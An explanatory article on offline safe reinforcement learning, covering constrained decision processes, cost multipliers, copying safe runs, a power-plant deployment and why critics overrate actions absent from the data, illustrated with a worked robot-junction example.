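# Offline safe reinforcement learning and why out-of-distribution actions break probabilistic-inference policy optimization

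## What problem does offline safe reinforcement learning pose?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, to make a sequence of decisions in which each choice changes the situation for the next. After each action, the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and it adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures damage or danger, and limits how much cost the agent may accumulate. In offline safe reinforcement learning, the agent also cannot try actions out. It has only a fixed record of what an earlier driver, physician or controller did and the rewards and costs that followed. From that record, it must find a way of acting that collects a lot of reward and keeps its expected cost under the limit.

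In some settings, offline learning is almost the only option. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine, where nobody would let a half-trained program treat patients but treatment histories already exist. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) takes the case of ships in the Singapore Strait, where heavy traffic shares narrow lanes and trial and error could cause a collision. Learning from recorded data also does no damage during training, an advantage that *CDCP* (2026) stresses over methods that learn by acting.

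### States, actions and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the agent is in a *state* $s_t$, which describes everything that affects what can happen next (for example, a delivery robot's position and speed, and the people nearby). The agent takes an *action* $a_t$ and receives a *reward* $r(s_t,a_t)$. The world then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action probability 1 in each state.

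The agent's aim is a large total over time, so a good policy will sometimes accept a poor reward now for better ones later. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives five steps from now adds about 5.9 to the total. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the process has no end. Since both the policy and the world may involve chance, the theory works with the expected total,

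$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\right].$$

One score for a whole policy does not help much with choosing an action in a particular state. For that one needs the *Q-value*, the expected discounted total after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

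Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the *Bellman equation*. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. If an action pays 1 at once and leads to a state worth 10, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the action is worth $1 + 0.9\times 10 = 10$. In symbols:

$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a),\;a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\left[Q_r^{\pi}(s',a')\right].$$

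Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi$ takes there. The Q-value appears on both sides of the equation, which gives an iterative procedure for computing it. One starts from any guess, computes the right-hand side for every state and action, replaces the guess with the results, and repeats. As Levine and colleagues note, the guesses converge to the true Q-values. This assumes that one can compute the right-hand side exactly and keep a separate entry for every state and action, which real problems rarely allow. The action $a'$ comes from the policy under evaluation, and the equation does not require that anyone has ever taken it.

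### A limit on expected cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* has all these parts and one more, a cost $c(s,a)\ge 0$ that the agent incurs alongside the reward. The cost may be a plain alarm signal, 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, or it may vary continuously with the distance to the boundary of what is allowed; Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, mention both. Cost has its own expected discounted total $J_c(\pi)$ and its own Q-value $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$. To get them, write $c$ for $r$ in the formulas above, the Bellman equation included. The task is then

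$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,$$

where $d$ is the *cost limit*.

This is a weaker guarantee than the word "safe" may suggest. The limit applies to an average, so single runs may exceed it. Discounting weakens it further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an accident at step 100 counts for a little over a third as much as the same accident at the start. Some work does not discount costs. For example, *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adds up the costs over an episode of bounded length. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires an expected cost of exactly zero, which allows no violations because costs cannot be negative. A positive limit on expected cost is more common. Of the two methods whose problems are covered later, CVPO uses such a limit and MPO has no cost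 constraint.

A robot reaches a junction where it can take one of three actions. Total reward and cost are counted from the junction onward. The robot makes no choices after that, so the Q-values below are the same for every policy. The cost limit is 3.

| Action | True $Q_r$ | True $Q_c$ | Present in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Go fast | 6 | 4 | yes |
| Cut across | 2 | 10 | no |

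Going fast has the highest reward but exceeds the cost limit. Cutting across has the lowest reward and the highest cost. If the robot had to take the same action every time, it would have to go slowly, for a reward of 4, but it can do better by choosing at random between going fast and going slowly. If it goes fast with probability $p$ and slowly otherwise, its expected reward is $4+2p$ and its expected cost is $1+3p$. The expected cost reaches the limit of 3 at $p=2/3$, where the expected reward is $5\tfrac{1}{3}$, the highest of any policy within the limit.

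So the best permissible policy goes fast in two runs out of three, and going fast has an expected cost of 4. The average comes out at 3, as the limit requires, although most runs involve an action that would break the limit if the robot took it every time. Whoever finds that unacceptable wants a different constraint. (A demand for zero cost would go too far the other way here, since even going slowly costs 1.)

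Without a cost limit, some deterministic policy is always among the best. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this is not always true with a limit, so the best policy may need to choose between actions at random. A theorem in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that with $M$ limits, an optimal policy needs at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy uses. The junction has one limit, and its best policy uses one extra action, sometimes going fast instead of always going slowly.

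### A price on cost

Many algorithms handle the limit by charging for cost. The charge per unit is the *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda\ge 0$, and it folds the limit into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_c(\pi)-d\right).$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and a larger and larger $\lambda$ pushes the whole expression down without end, so such a policy cannot win. If a policy stays under the limit, the smallest value comes at $\lambda=0$, and only the reward remains. Under mild conditions one may swap the maximum and the minimum. One can then hold $\lambda$ fixed for a while and look for the best policy at that price. The term $\lambda d$ is a constant at that stage, and what the policy has to maximise, in each state, is the average over its actions of

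$$Q_r^{\pi}(s,a)-\lambda\, Q_c^{\pi}(s,a).$$

This difference is itself a Q-value. Subtract $\lambda$ times the Bellman equation for cost from the one for reward, and the result is the Bellman equation of an ordinary, unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) calls the combined quantity the Lagrangian reward and reads the multiplier as a price. At the junction, three prices give these values:

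| Action | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=2/3$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Go fast | 6 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Cut across | 2 | −4.67 | −8 |

The robot goes fast when the multiplier $\lambda$ is 0 and slowly when it is 1. The switch comes at $2/3$, the optimal multiplier. At $\lambda=2/3$, always going slowly, always going fast and every mixture of the two score equally well, but always going fast breaks the limit, so finding the optimal multiplier is not enough to solve the problem. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows that although the optimal policy maximises the combined objective at the optimal multiplier, in general so do many other policies that do not solve the original problem.

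Algorithms therefore tend to keep adjusting $\lambda$ while they train the policy, raising it when expected cost is above $d$ and lowering it when expected cost is below $d$. Suppose that in every round the robot takes the action with the highest combined value, and that $\lambda$ then changes by a small multiple of (expected cost − 3). A fast round raises $\lambda$ by one unit and a slow round lowers it by two. Because $\lambda$ ends up hovering around $2/3$, its increases and decreases must cancel, so fast rounds come twice as often as slow ones. The robot's actions, averaged over the rounds, therefore match the best mixture.

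All of this used the true Q-values. According to *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most existing offline methods adjust their multipliers in this general way, but they must use estimates of cost because they cannot send the robot through the junction to measure it.

### The record and the policy behind it

The raw material for those estimates is a dataset

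$$\mathcal{D}=\{(s,a,r,c,s')\},$$

in which every entry records one step: the state, the action taken there, the reward and the cost that followed, and the next state. No entry contains a Q-value. An offline method has to work out from single steps what whole courses of action are worth.

The *behaviour policy* $\beta$ is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. The learner usually does not have access to it and can at best estimate it from how often each action occurs in similar states. $\beta$ does not have to be safe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) assumes that the data contain both safe and unsafe trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of steps in one run). Liu, Guo and colleagues deliberately built such variety into their test data by training policies under a range of cost limits on 38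 simulated tasks, from robot control to driving. They then pooled the runs and removed those that crowded together at similar totals of reward and cost, which left more than 75,000 trajectories.

*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that discarding the unsafe runs and imitating the rest often discards the high rewards too, and that a good learner should instead be able to join safe stretches of otherwise unsafe runs. In the junction example, if every fast run has a cost of exactly 4, a filter that removes runs with a cost above 3 removes all the fast ones. The imitator then goes slowly and gets a reward of 4, when $5\tfrac{1}{3}$ was available.

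Reinforcement learning methods are also classified by how they get their data. An *on-policy* method updates the current policy with experience that policy has just collected. An *off-policy* method can use steps taken by other policies, typically earlier versions of the one in training, but it usually keeps collecting new steps as well. An *offline* method trains only on $\mathcal{D}$, which is collected once, and its policy does not act until training is finished. In principle, an off-policy algorithm can be run offline by filling its memory with $\mathcal{D}$ and setting the number of new steps to zero. Levine and colleagues describe this recipe and warn that it does not always work.

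### Actions outside the record

An *out-of-distribution action* is one that the behaviour policy never, or almost never, took in a given state. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Fu et al., 2019) uses the term in this sense, and also uses a version with a threshold, which rules out every action whose $\beta(a\mid s)$ falls below a chosen small number. A threshold is more useful than a strict "never" because a single entry in the data is weak evidence, and because continuous actions, such as steering angles, hardly ever repeat exactly, so $\beta(a\mid s)$ has to be a density anyway.

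Whether an action is out of distribution depends on the state in which it is taken. A robot may have cut across an empty yard hundreds of times, so the record contains many examples of that action. Cutting across at the junction is still out of distribution if no robot ever did it there.

Once a new policy runs in the world, it may also reach states that $\beta$ never visited, but this problem does not arise during training. Offline methods commonly fit a *critic*, a learned function (usually a neural network) that estimates a Q-value, by making the two sides of the Bellman equation agree on the recorded steps. The quantities $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ all come from $\mathcal{D}$, but the policy in training supplies $a'$. So, as Levine and colleagues observe, the critic receives familiar states throughout training, and only the action can be new. The same holds for the cost critic, with $c$ in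 place of $r$.

An out-of-distribution action may be the best one available, overlooked by whoever produced the record, and a policy must depart from $\beta$ in some way to improve on it. Levine and colleagues therefore describe offline learning as a matter of counterfactual questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The record has good evidence about some departures. It contains both slow and fast passages through the junction, so a learner can estimate the value of mixing them in new proportions. But it has no evidence about cutting across. The true values of 2 and 10 for that action appear nowhere in $\mathcal{D}$, and the record would be exactly the same if cutting across were quick and harmless, so the critics' estimates for it are guesses that no entry can correct.

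## How does it differ from learning safely online?

An agent that learns online can find out about cutting across by trying it. The attempt has an expected cost of 10, more than three times the limit, but it adds an example of that action to the data. An offline agent cannot collect new data, and most of the differences in the table follow from that.

| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the data | The agent, with the policy it is training | Other people or programs, before training starts |
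| When the agent can break the limit | During training and afterwards | Only once its policy runs in the world |
| What exploration is for | Finding better actions and correcting wrong estimates | There is none during training |
| What moves $\lambda$ | The measured cost of recent runs | The cost critic's estimate |
| How one checks a finished policy | Run it and count the cost | Estimate its cost from the record, then supervise its first runs |

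Online training can itself cause damage. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most deep learning methods in this field aim for a policy that is safe after training and ignore violations during it. A correction system, or a person who blocks dangerous actions, can guard against these violations, but many methods need so many trials that this protection becomes expensive. Offline training avoids the damage but does not make the finished policy any safer. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, describe the offline stage as learning to be safe, as opposed to learning safely.

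### Measured cost and estimated cost

To adjust $\lambda$, an online algorithm can run the current policy a few times and average the total cost, while an offline one has to rely on the cost critic. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepThermal*, a system for coal-fired power plants, use the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]-d\right)\right\},$$

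where $\alpha$ is a small step size. This is the same rule that made $\lambda$ hover around $2/3$ at the junction, except that $Q_c$ is now a learned estimate.

Suppose that the cost critic is one unit too low for both recorded actions. Going fast then has an estimated cost of exactly 3, so the bracket is zero and $\lambda$ stays the same, even though the robot goes fast every time at a true expected cost of 4. Online, the measured average of 4 would raise $\lambda$ again. A reward critic that is one unit too low everywhere would change nothing, because the actions keep their order. Even a small constant error in the cost critic matters, because the algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed number. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason why offline methods with a cost limit so often produce policies that are either unsafe or too cautious.

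Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that online constrained methods do not carry over directly to offline learning because they rely on on-policy data. That is slightly too broad, since CVPO, an inference method, also learns from steps that earlier versions of its policy took. But CVPO was also designed for an agent that keeps collecting new steps.

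Evaluating the finished policy raises the same difficulty. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data from other policies to estimate how a policy would perform. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends it for industrial controllers because plants keep long records and trying an untested controller is costly. But off-policy evaluation cannot fill gaps in the record, such as the cost of cutting across.

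Researchers mostly avoid this problem because their test tasks are simulations. For their benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained each method under three cost limits with three random seeds, then ran the resulting policies for 20 episodes. The published scores of offline methods therefore come from online tests. A hospital that has only treatment histories must decide whether to use a policy before it has such a score.

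### The correction loop

Suppose one robot learns online and another learns offline, and their critics start with the same mistake. The reward critic gives cutting across a higher value than going fast, and the cost critic gives it the same low estimated cost as going slowly. Both policies shift towards cutting across because it seems best for both reward and cost.

The online robot then cuts across. The reward averages 2 and the cost 10, the new entries join the training data, and the critics' estimates move towards the true values. The measured cost also raises $\lambda$. Cutting across soon looks bad, and the policy returns to the other two actions. If each attempt removes half of the remaining error, five attempts remove about 97% of it. Their expected total cost is 50, compared with 15 for five runs at the limit.

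The offline robot's policy shifts in the same way, but the robot does not act on it. The critics keep training on the same slow and fast passages, which cannot correct their guesses about cutting across. Another thousand such passages would not help either. Siegel, Springenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Keep Doing What Worked*, write that when learning from a fixed dataset, "this feedback loop is broken, and correction never occurs". They add that some researchers have had success with fixed data where the agent picks from a small set of actions. With continuous actions, such as the torques in a robot's joints, the usual off-policy algorithms fail.

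Even online, the loop mainly corrects estimates that are too favourable. When the agent chooses an overrated action, the result exposes the error, but it may never choose an underrated one. If the critic valued going fast at 3, a robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep going slowly and never learn that going fast is worth 6. Online agents therefore explore, for example by taking a random action now and then. Exploration is risky under a cost limit, because a random action at the junction may well be cutting across.

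### What the record has to contain

An offline learner cannot add to its data, so a great deal depends on what the data already contains. Liu and colleagues plot each recorded run by its total cost and total reward. In their transformer paper, they then compare the highest reward among runs within the limit with the highest reward among runs at or above it. If every fast run at the junction has a cost of exactly 4, the highest reward is 4 within the limit and 6 at or above it. The highest-reward runs are then the dangerous ones, so a learner that maximizes reward will break the limit. If the highest-reward runs are also safe, a learner may stay within the limit even if it ignores cost.

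Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the runs that combined high reward with excessive cost, then training ordinary offline methods, with no cost limit, on the rest. The resulting policies were much safer than those trained on the full data. This fits the idea, but some improvement was to be expected, because the deletion also removed examples from which a method could have learned dangerous behavior. They describe the link between this gap and a problem's difficulty as a conjecture, apply it only to datasets from the same task, and warn that lucky runs can distort it.

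The amount and accuracy of the data also matter. When Liu and colleagues varied the number of recorded runs in their benchmark, most methods produced policies with lower costs when they had more data. They also relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward, and the performance of several methods fell sharply. A faulty sensor could have the same effect with real data.

Data from several sources can mislead a learner even when every entry is correct. Siegel and colleagues found that consistent behaviour aimed at a different task does more harm than random behaviour, because a learner can imitate the consistent pattern. The balance between safe and unsafe runs often depends on who happened to record them, and some methods correct for this. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents a method that learns from stretches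 of behaviour that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The method weights the two groups so that the user sets their relative influence, whatever their proportions in the data.

A limit may also be stricter than anything in the data. At the junction, no mixture of going slowly and going fast would meet a limit of 0.5, since going slowly already costs 1. A safer action might exist, but the data contain no evidence of one. In longer tasks, a policy can sometimes meet a stricter limit by combining parts of different runs. If one run is costly only in its first half, another only in its second, and the two pass through the same state in the middle, a policy that joins the two low-cost halves costs less than either run. Liu and colleagues have a more modest aim, which is to train one policy that serves many limits, but only limits between the lowest and highest total cost in the data.

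### Copying the safe runs

The simplest offline method is to imitate only the safe runs, as in the earlier junction example. This is a form of *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action in each state. It has no critic that could overrate an action, and the policy is unlikely to choose actions that are missing from the runs it copies.

The copying policy is hard to beat. Liu and colleagues found that it stayed within the cost limit on all five simulated robot tasks they tested, while five methods more elaborate than copying each exceeded the limit on at least two. Their own method, the constrained decision transformer, also stayed within the limit on every task and earned more reward, averaging 83 against the copying policy's 71 on a scale where 0 and 100 are the lowest and highest rewards in the data. They include the copying policy to check whether a method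 learns anything beyond imitation, and an offline method's extra complexity is not justified if it cannot beat copying.

The gap was widest on a task in which a drone has to fly fast between two boundaries, where the copying policy scored 33 and the transformer 64. A copying policy reproduces roughly the average of the safe runs, including those that earned little reward. It also has to be retrained on a new selection of runs whenever the limit changes.

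A policy that copies safe runs is not always safe either. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, copying safe runs on a driving task with difficult roads and sparse traffic led to an average cost of more than three times the limit. One possible cause is that small copying errors lead the car into situations that appear in none of the safe runs. Another is that some of the selected runs were safe only by luck, and how much this matters depends heavily on the share of safe behaviour in the dataset.

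Suppose a slow run at the junction always costs 1, while a fast run costs nothing half the time and 8 the other half, which still averages 4. If nine in ten recorded runs are fast, the filter keeps all the slow runs and the fast runs that cost nothing. The kept runs have an average cost of only 0.18, but 82% of them are fast. A robot that copies them goes fast 82% of the time, at a true expected cost of about 3.45, which breaks the limit. If only half the recorded runs had been fast, the same procedure would have led to an expected cost of 2.

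### A system in use

Zhan and colleagues used offline learning in four coal-fired power plants in China. These plants burn ground coal to make steam, and their operators constantly adjust valves, fans and coal feeds. Nobody would let a learning program experiment on a running boiler, and the process is too complicated to simulate accurately. But the plants store their sensor readings, so Zhan and colleagues used one to two years of data from more than 800 sensors, or between one and two million recorded steps for each unit.

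The reward is a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on combustion efficiency and 20% on lower nitrogen oxide emissions. The costs penalise violations of load, internal pressure and temperature requirements, and experts set their relative weights. The developers first trained a neural network on the records to predict what the plant does next, and the agent trains on both these predictions and the real data. The predictions are unreliable far from the recorded data, so the system adds small random disturbances to the input and discards a prediction if the output changes a lot. For the remaining predictions, it estimates how common each combination of state and action is in the real data and reduces the reward of the rare ones.

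The finished policy displays recommended settings to human operators, who adjust the plant themselves. At the Nanning power station, the developers compared efficiency before and after the operators began to follow the recommendations, in tests of 1 to 1.5 hours at three load levels. The largest gains were 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48%, reached within about an hour, while nitrogen oxide emissions stayed fairly stable. The developers estimate that a gain of half a per cent at a 600-megawatt unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

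This evidence is encouraging but limited. The tests were short and had no parallel control, so other changes in the plant during that hour could account for part of the gain. The figures also come from the system's developers, and *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), which lists the system among real deployments, repeats them. Operators carried out every change and could refuse a bad suggestion, so the tests cannot show whether the policy would respect the safety requirements on its own.

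*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and others for energy savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre.

The power-plant system also regains some of online learning's ability to correct mistakes. Every few months, the developers can retrain it on new records, which include what happened when operators followed its advice. The data would then show the results of any bad recommendation an operator had carried out, though months after the fact.

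### Fine-tuning after offline training

A faster way to restore the loop is to train the agent offline first, then let it keep learning in the world under supervision, where it starts from much better behaviour than random. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Gil and colleagues trained an agent on the records of a conventional controller that regulated acidity in open tanks of algae, then fine-tuned it daily on the live system. The agent tracked its targets better with less control effort. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER, a cooling controller for commercial buildings, which was trained offline because exploring in an occupied building is expensive and unsafe. In live tests at two sites, it usually chose the permitted action with the lowest predicted energy use, but occasionally explored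 where its predictions were uncertain.

Cao and colleagues note that directly fine-tuning a policy online after it has been trained offline usually makes it worse and less safe at first. Their system for camera-guided robots, FOSP, starts from a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state, reward and cost of an action. In the offline stage, they train the critic with a technique that favours actions from the data, and the policy to stay in states with no predicted future cost or return to them quickly.

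For the online stage, Cao and colleagues keep the offline policy and add a new one beside it, a technique called *policy expansion*. The system samples from the policies' candidate actions, favoring those with higher Q-values under the critic from the offline stage. This lets the new policy learn from live experience while the old one still supplies familiar actions. They report almost no safety cost on simulated tasks, and that a real robot arm adapted to unfamiliar danger zones after a few trials.

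If the critic from the offline stage still overestimates the value of cutting across when the robot returns to the junction, the robot is likely to choose that action early on. The estimate will improve only after the robot has actually cut across.

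## Why are actions missing from the data given values that are too high?

The data provide no evidence about cutting across, so the critic's estimate of its value could be too high or too low. For reward, though, nearly all the estimates that harm the policy are too high. This happens because the critic extrapolates, the policy chooses the actions with the highest estimates, bootstrapping copies those estimates into earlier states, and no new data correct them.

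### From a guess to a wrong turn

Training fits the critic by shrinking the squared difference

$$\left(Q(s,a)-\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\right]\right)^2,$$

averaged over the recorded steps. It holds the bracket, called the *target*, fixed and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards it. The pair $(s,a)$ always comes from the record, so no training step ever moves the value of cutting across at the junction towards the truth. That value depends on how the network continues the pattern it has fitted elsewhere. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake *extrapolation error*.

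Many critics are networks of rectified linear units, which compute a function made of straight pieces. Beyond the data, the last piece continues in the same direction. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), this is a key source of overestimates, because values that rise towards the edge of the data keep rising past it. Suppose the critic receives the robot's action as a single number: 1 for going slowly, 2 for going fast and 3.5 for cutting across. A straight line through the recorded values, 4 and 6, reaches 9 at 3.5, where the true value is 2.

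In another problem the line might slope downwards, and extrapolation errors could average zero. The robot's choices would still be biased if it took the action with the highest estimated reward. With an estimate of −5 for cutting across, it would still go fast, but with an estimate of 9 it would cut across.

Suppose the error in the estimate for cutting across is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 7, and the other two estimates are exact. The robot then cuts across about 28% of the time. The highest of the three estimates averages 7.2, although no action is worth more than 6, and the robot collects an average reward of 4.9.

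The bias grows with the number of candidates. Among ten equally good actions whose estimates have independent standard normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 on average, and among a hundred by about 2.5. Estimates for similar torques in a robot's joint share much of their error, so a continuous range of actions behaves like a limited number of independent draws, but a search over it still covers many regions without data. When the aim is to minimise a quantity such as cost, the same search picks out underestimates, and *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes the problem in this form.

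Bootstrapping then spreads the error to states where the data are good. Suppose a corridor of ten recorded steps, all with zero reward, leads to the junction, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Since the policy would now cut across, the critic's value for entering the corridor is $9\times 0.99^{10}\approx 8.1$. The true value for a robot that cuts across is about 1.8, so the error of 7 at the junction is still about 6.3 ten steps earlier. If the corridor begins at a fork whose other branch is worth 7, the robot wrongly enters the corridor, even if the data contain thousands of passages through that fork.

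Each step back can also add an error of its own. Kumar and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, write $\zeta_k$ for the critic's total error after $k$ rounds of training and $\delta_k$ for the new error in round $k$, and show that

$$\zeta_k(s,a)\le\delta_k(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right].$$

If every round adds an error of at most $\delta$, the total can reach $\delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. An error of 0.05 per round would be too small to change any choice at the junction, but it could build up to 5 if the errors never cancel. Selection makes this worst case more likely because it favours errors of the same sign.

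An online agent could correct the estimate by trying the action. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can help online learning because they lead the agent to try unfamiliar actions. An offline agent can't try the action, so the estimate of 9 stays in the critic and in every target that uses it.

### The first experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues tested a standard off-policy algorithm, DDPG, on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained it on three kinds of data, with a million steps of each, and did not let it interact with the environment.

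| Data | Source | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything another agent did while learning, with a lot of random noise in its actions | Unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | The steps of another agent as it learned, with both agents training on the same data | Much worse than the other agent in every trial |
| Imitation | The steps of a trained expert | Rapidly growing value estimates, and failure to learn the task |

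The concurrent test is the most revealing because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that went into the data, so only its mistakes were corrected. The imitation result seems odd because the expert's data had the best behaviour, but those data contain little evidence of what mistakes lead to, since an expert rarely makes them.

Their remedy, *batch-constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), uses a generative model to propose actions that resemble the recorded ones in the current state. A second network may adjust each proposal slightly, and the policy takes the proposal with the highest estimated value. At the junction, the model would propose going slowly or fast, so the estimate of 9 for cutting across would have no effect. BCQ imitates the data when it uses a single proposal and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning as the proposals become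 more numerous and the adjustments larger.

In tests by Fujimoto and colleagues, only BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy every time, although behaviour cloning did best on expert data. BCQ also did well on 100,000 steps from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise. They prove that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, a simpler version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the data, if the data consists of complete episodes. In practice, however, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that even the existing offline methods failed to outperform the behaviour policy when the data came from a single policy.

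Kumar and colleagues objected that BCQ keeps the policy too close to the data. Suppose that at the junction the behaviour policy went slowly 90% of the time and fast 10%. A policy that keeps these proportions earns 4.2, well below the $5\tfrac{1}{3}$ available within the cost limit, even though the data contain both actions the better policy needs.

Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), therefore aims for a *support constraint*. The policy may use only actions whose probability under $\beta$ reaches a threshold, but it may mix those actions in any proportions. The threshold matters: 0.05 would permit both going slowly and going fast, whereas 0.2 would rule out going fast. Their analysis bounds how far the final policy can fall short of the best one by

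$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar{\delta}+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\alpha(\Pi)\right],$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of permitted policies and $\bar{\delta}$ is a measure of the critic's new errors. $C(\Pi)$ grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, and $\alpha(\Pi)$ grows as the restriction excludes better policies. A looser restriction therefore raises the first term and lowers the second. At $\gamma=0.99$ the factor in front is 9,900, so the bound is more useful for understanding this trade-off than for predicting performance.

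In practice $\beta$ is unknown, so BEAR draws a few actions from the data and a few from the policy, and limits the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between the two samples. With small samples, this distance depends mainly on whether the two sets cover the same range of actions. On a million steps from a half-trained policy, BEAR clearly outperformed both BCQ and an ordinary off-policy method. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the distance with a KL divergence, which also compares the proportions of actions, results on such data got worse. BEAR's performance still sometimes declined in long training runs.

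Two of their other results support the explanation that unseen actions cause the overestimates. On expert data, an ordinary method produced huge value estimates while its actual returns were negative, and adding more expert data did not help. On data from a random policy, ordinary methods often did well. A random policy is a poor one to imitate, but its data includes every action, so no action is out of distribution.

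### Noise, selection and divergence

The word "overestimation" often covers three different faults: noise from sparse data, the selection of positive errors, and divergence of the critic.

Noise shrinks as relevant data accumulate. If the reward for going fast varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the average falls from 1 with four runs to 0.1 with 400. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this with a simple regression whose fitted line approaches the truth as observations are added. Extra expert data still fails to help because an expert mostly repeats actions that are already in the record. Giving some entries more weight can help if the new policy often goes fast and the record contains only a few fast runs, but it cannot reconstruct state-action pairs that are absent altogether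 (*Frictional Q-Learning*, 2025).

Selection occurs in online learning too, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says offline learning adds a second difficulty because the selected action may lie outside the data. A common online remedy is double Q-learning. In the version described by *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026), one network selects the action and another estimates its value. If their errors are independent, the second network will often give a lower value to an action that the first overrates. But two networks trained on the same slow and fast runs may both extrapolate the same upward trend and assign cutting across a value of 9. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) argues that double Q-learning, slowly updated target networks and large datasets reduce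 offline overestimation only slightly.

A critic can ruin a policy even if its values don't diverge (grow without limit). An estimate that settles at 9 is enough to make the robot cut across. Divergence needs a further mechanism, which *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2023) traces to how the network generalises between actions.

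Changing a network's weights to raise its output for one input usually changes its output for other inputs too. The *neural tangent kernel* measures this link. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights,

$$k(x,x')=\left\langle\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x),\,\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x')\right\rangle.$$

The larger the kernel, the more a small update at $x$ moves the output at $x'$. This effect can be strong even when the two inputs are far apart. In a small test network, Yue and colleagues found that an update that changed the output at (0.1, 0.2) changed it about 4.5 times as much at (4, 4). The network is close to linear far from the data, so a change in its slope moves the output more at more distant points.

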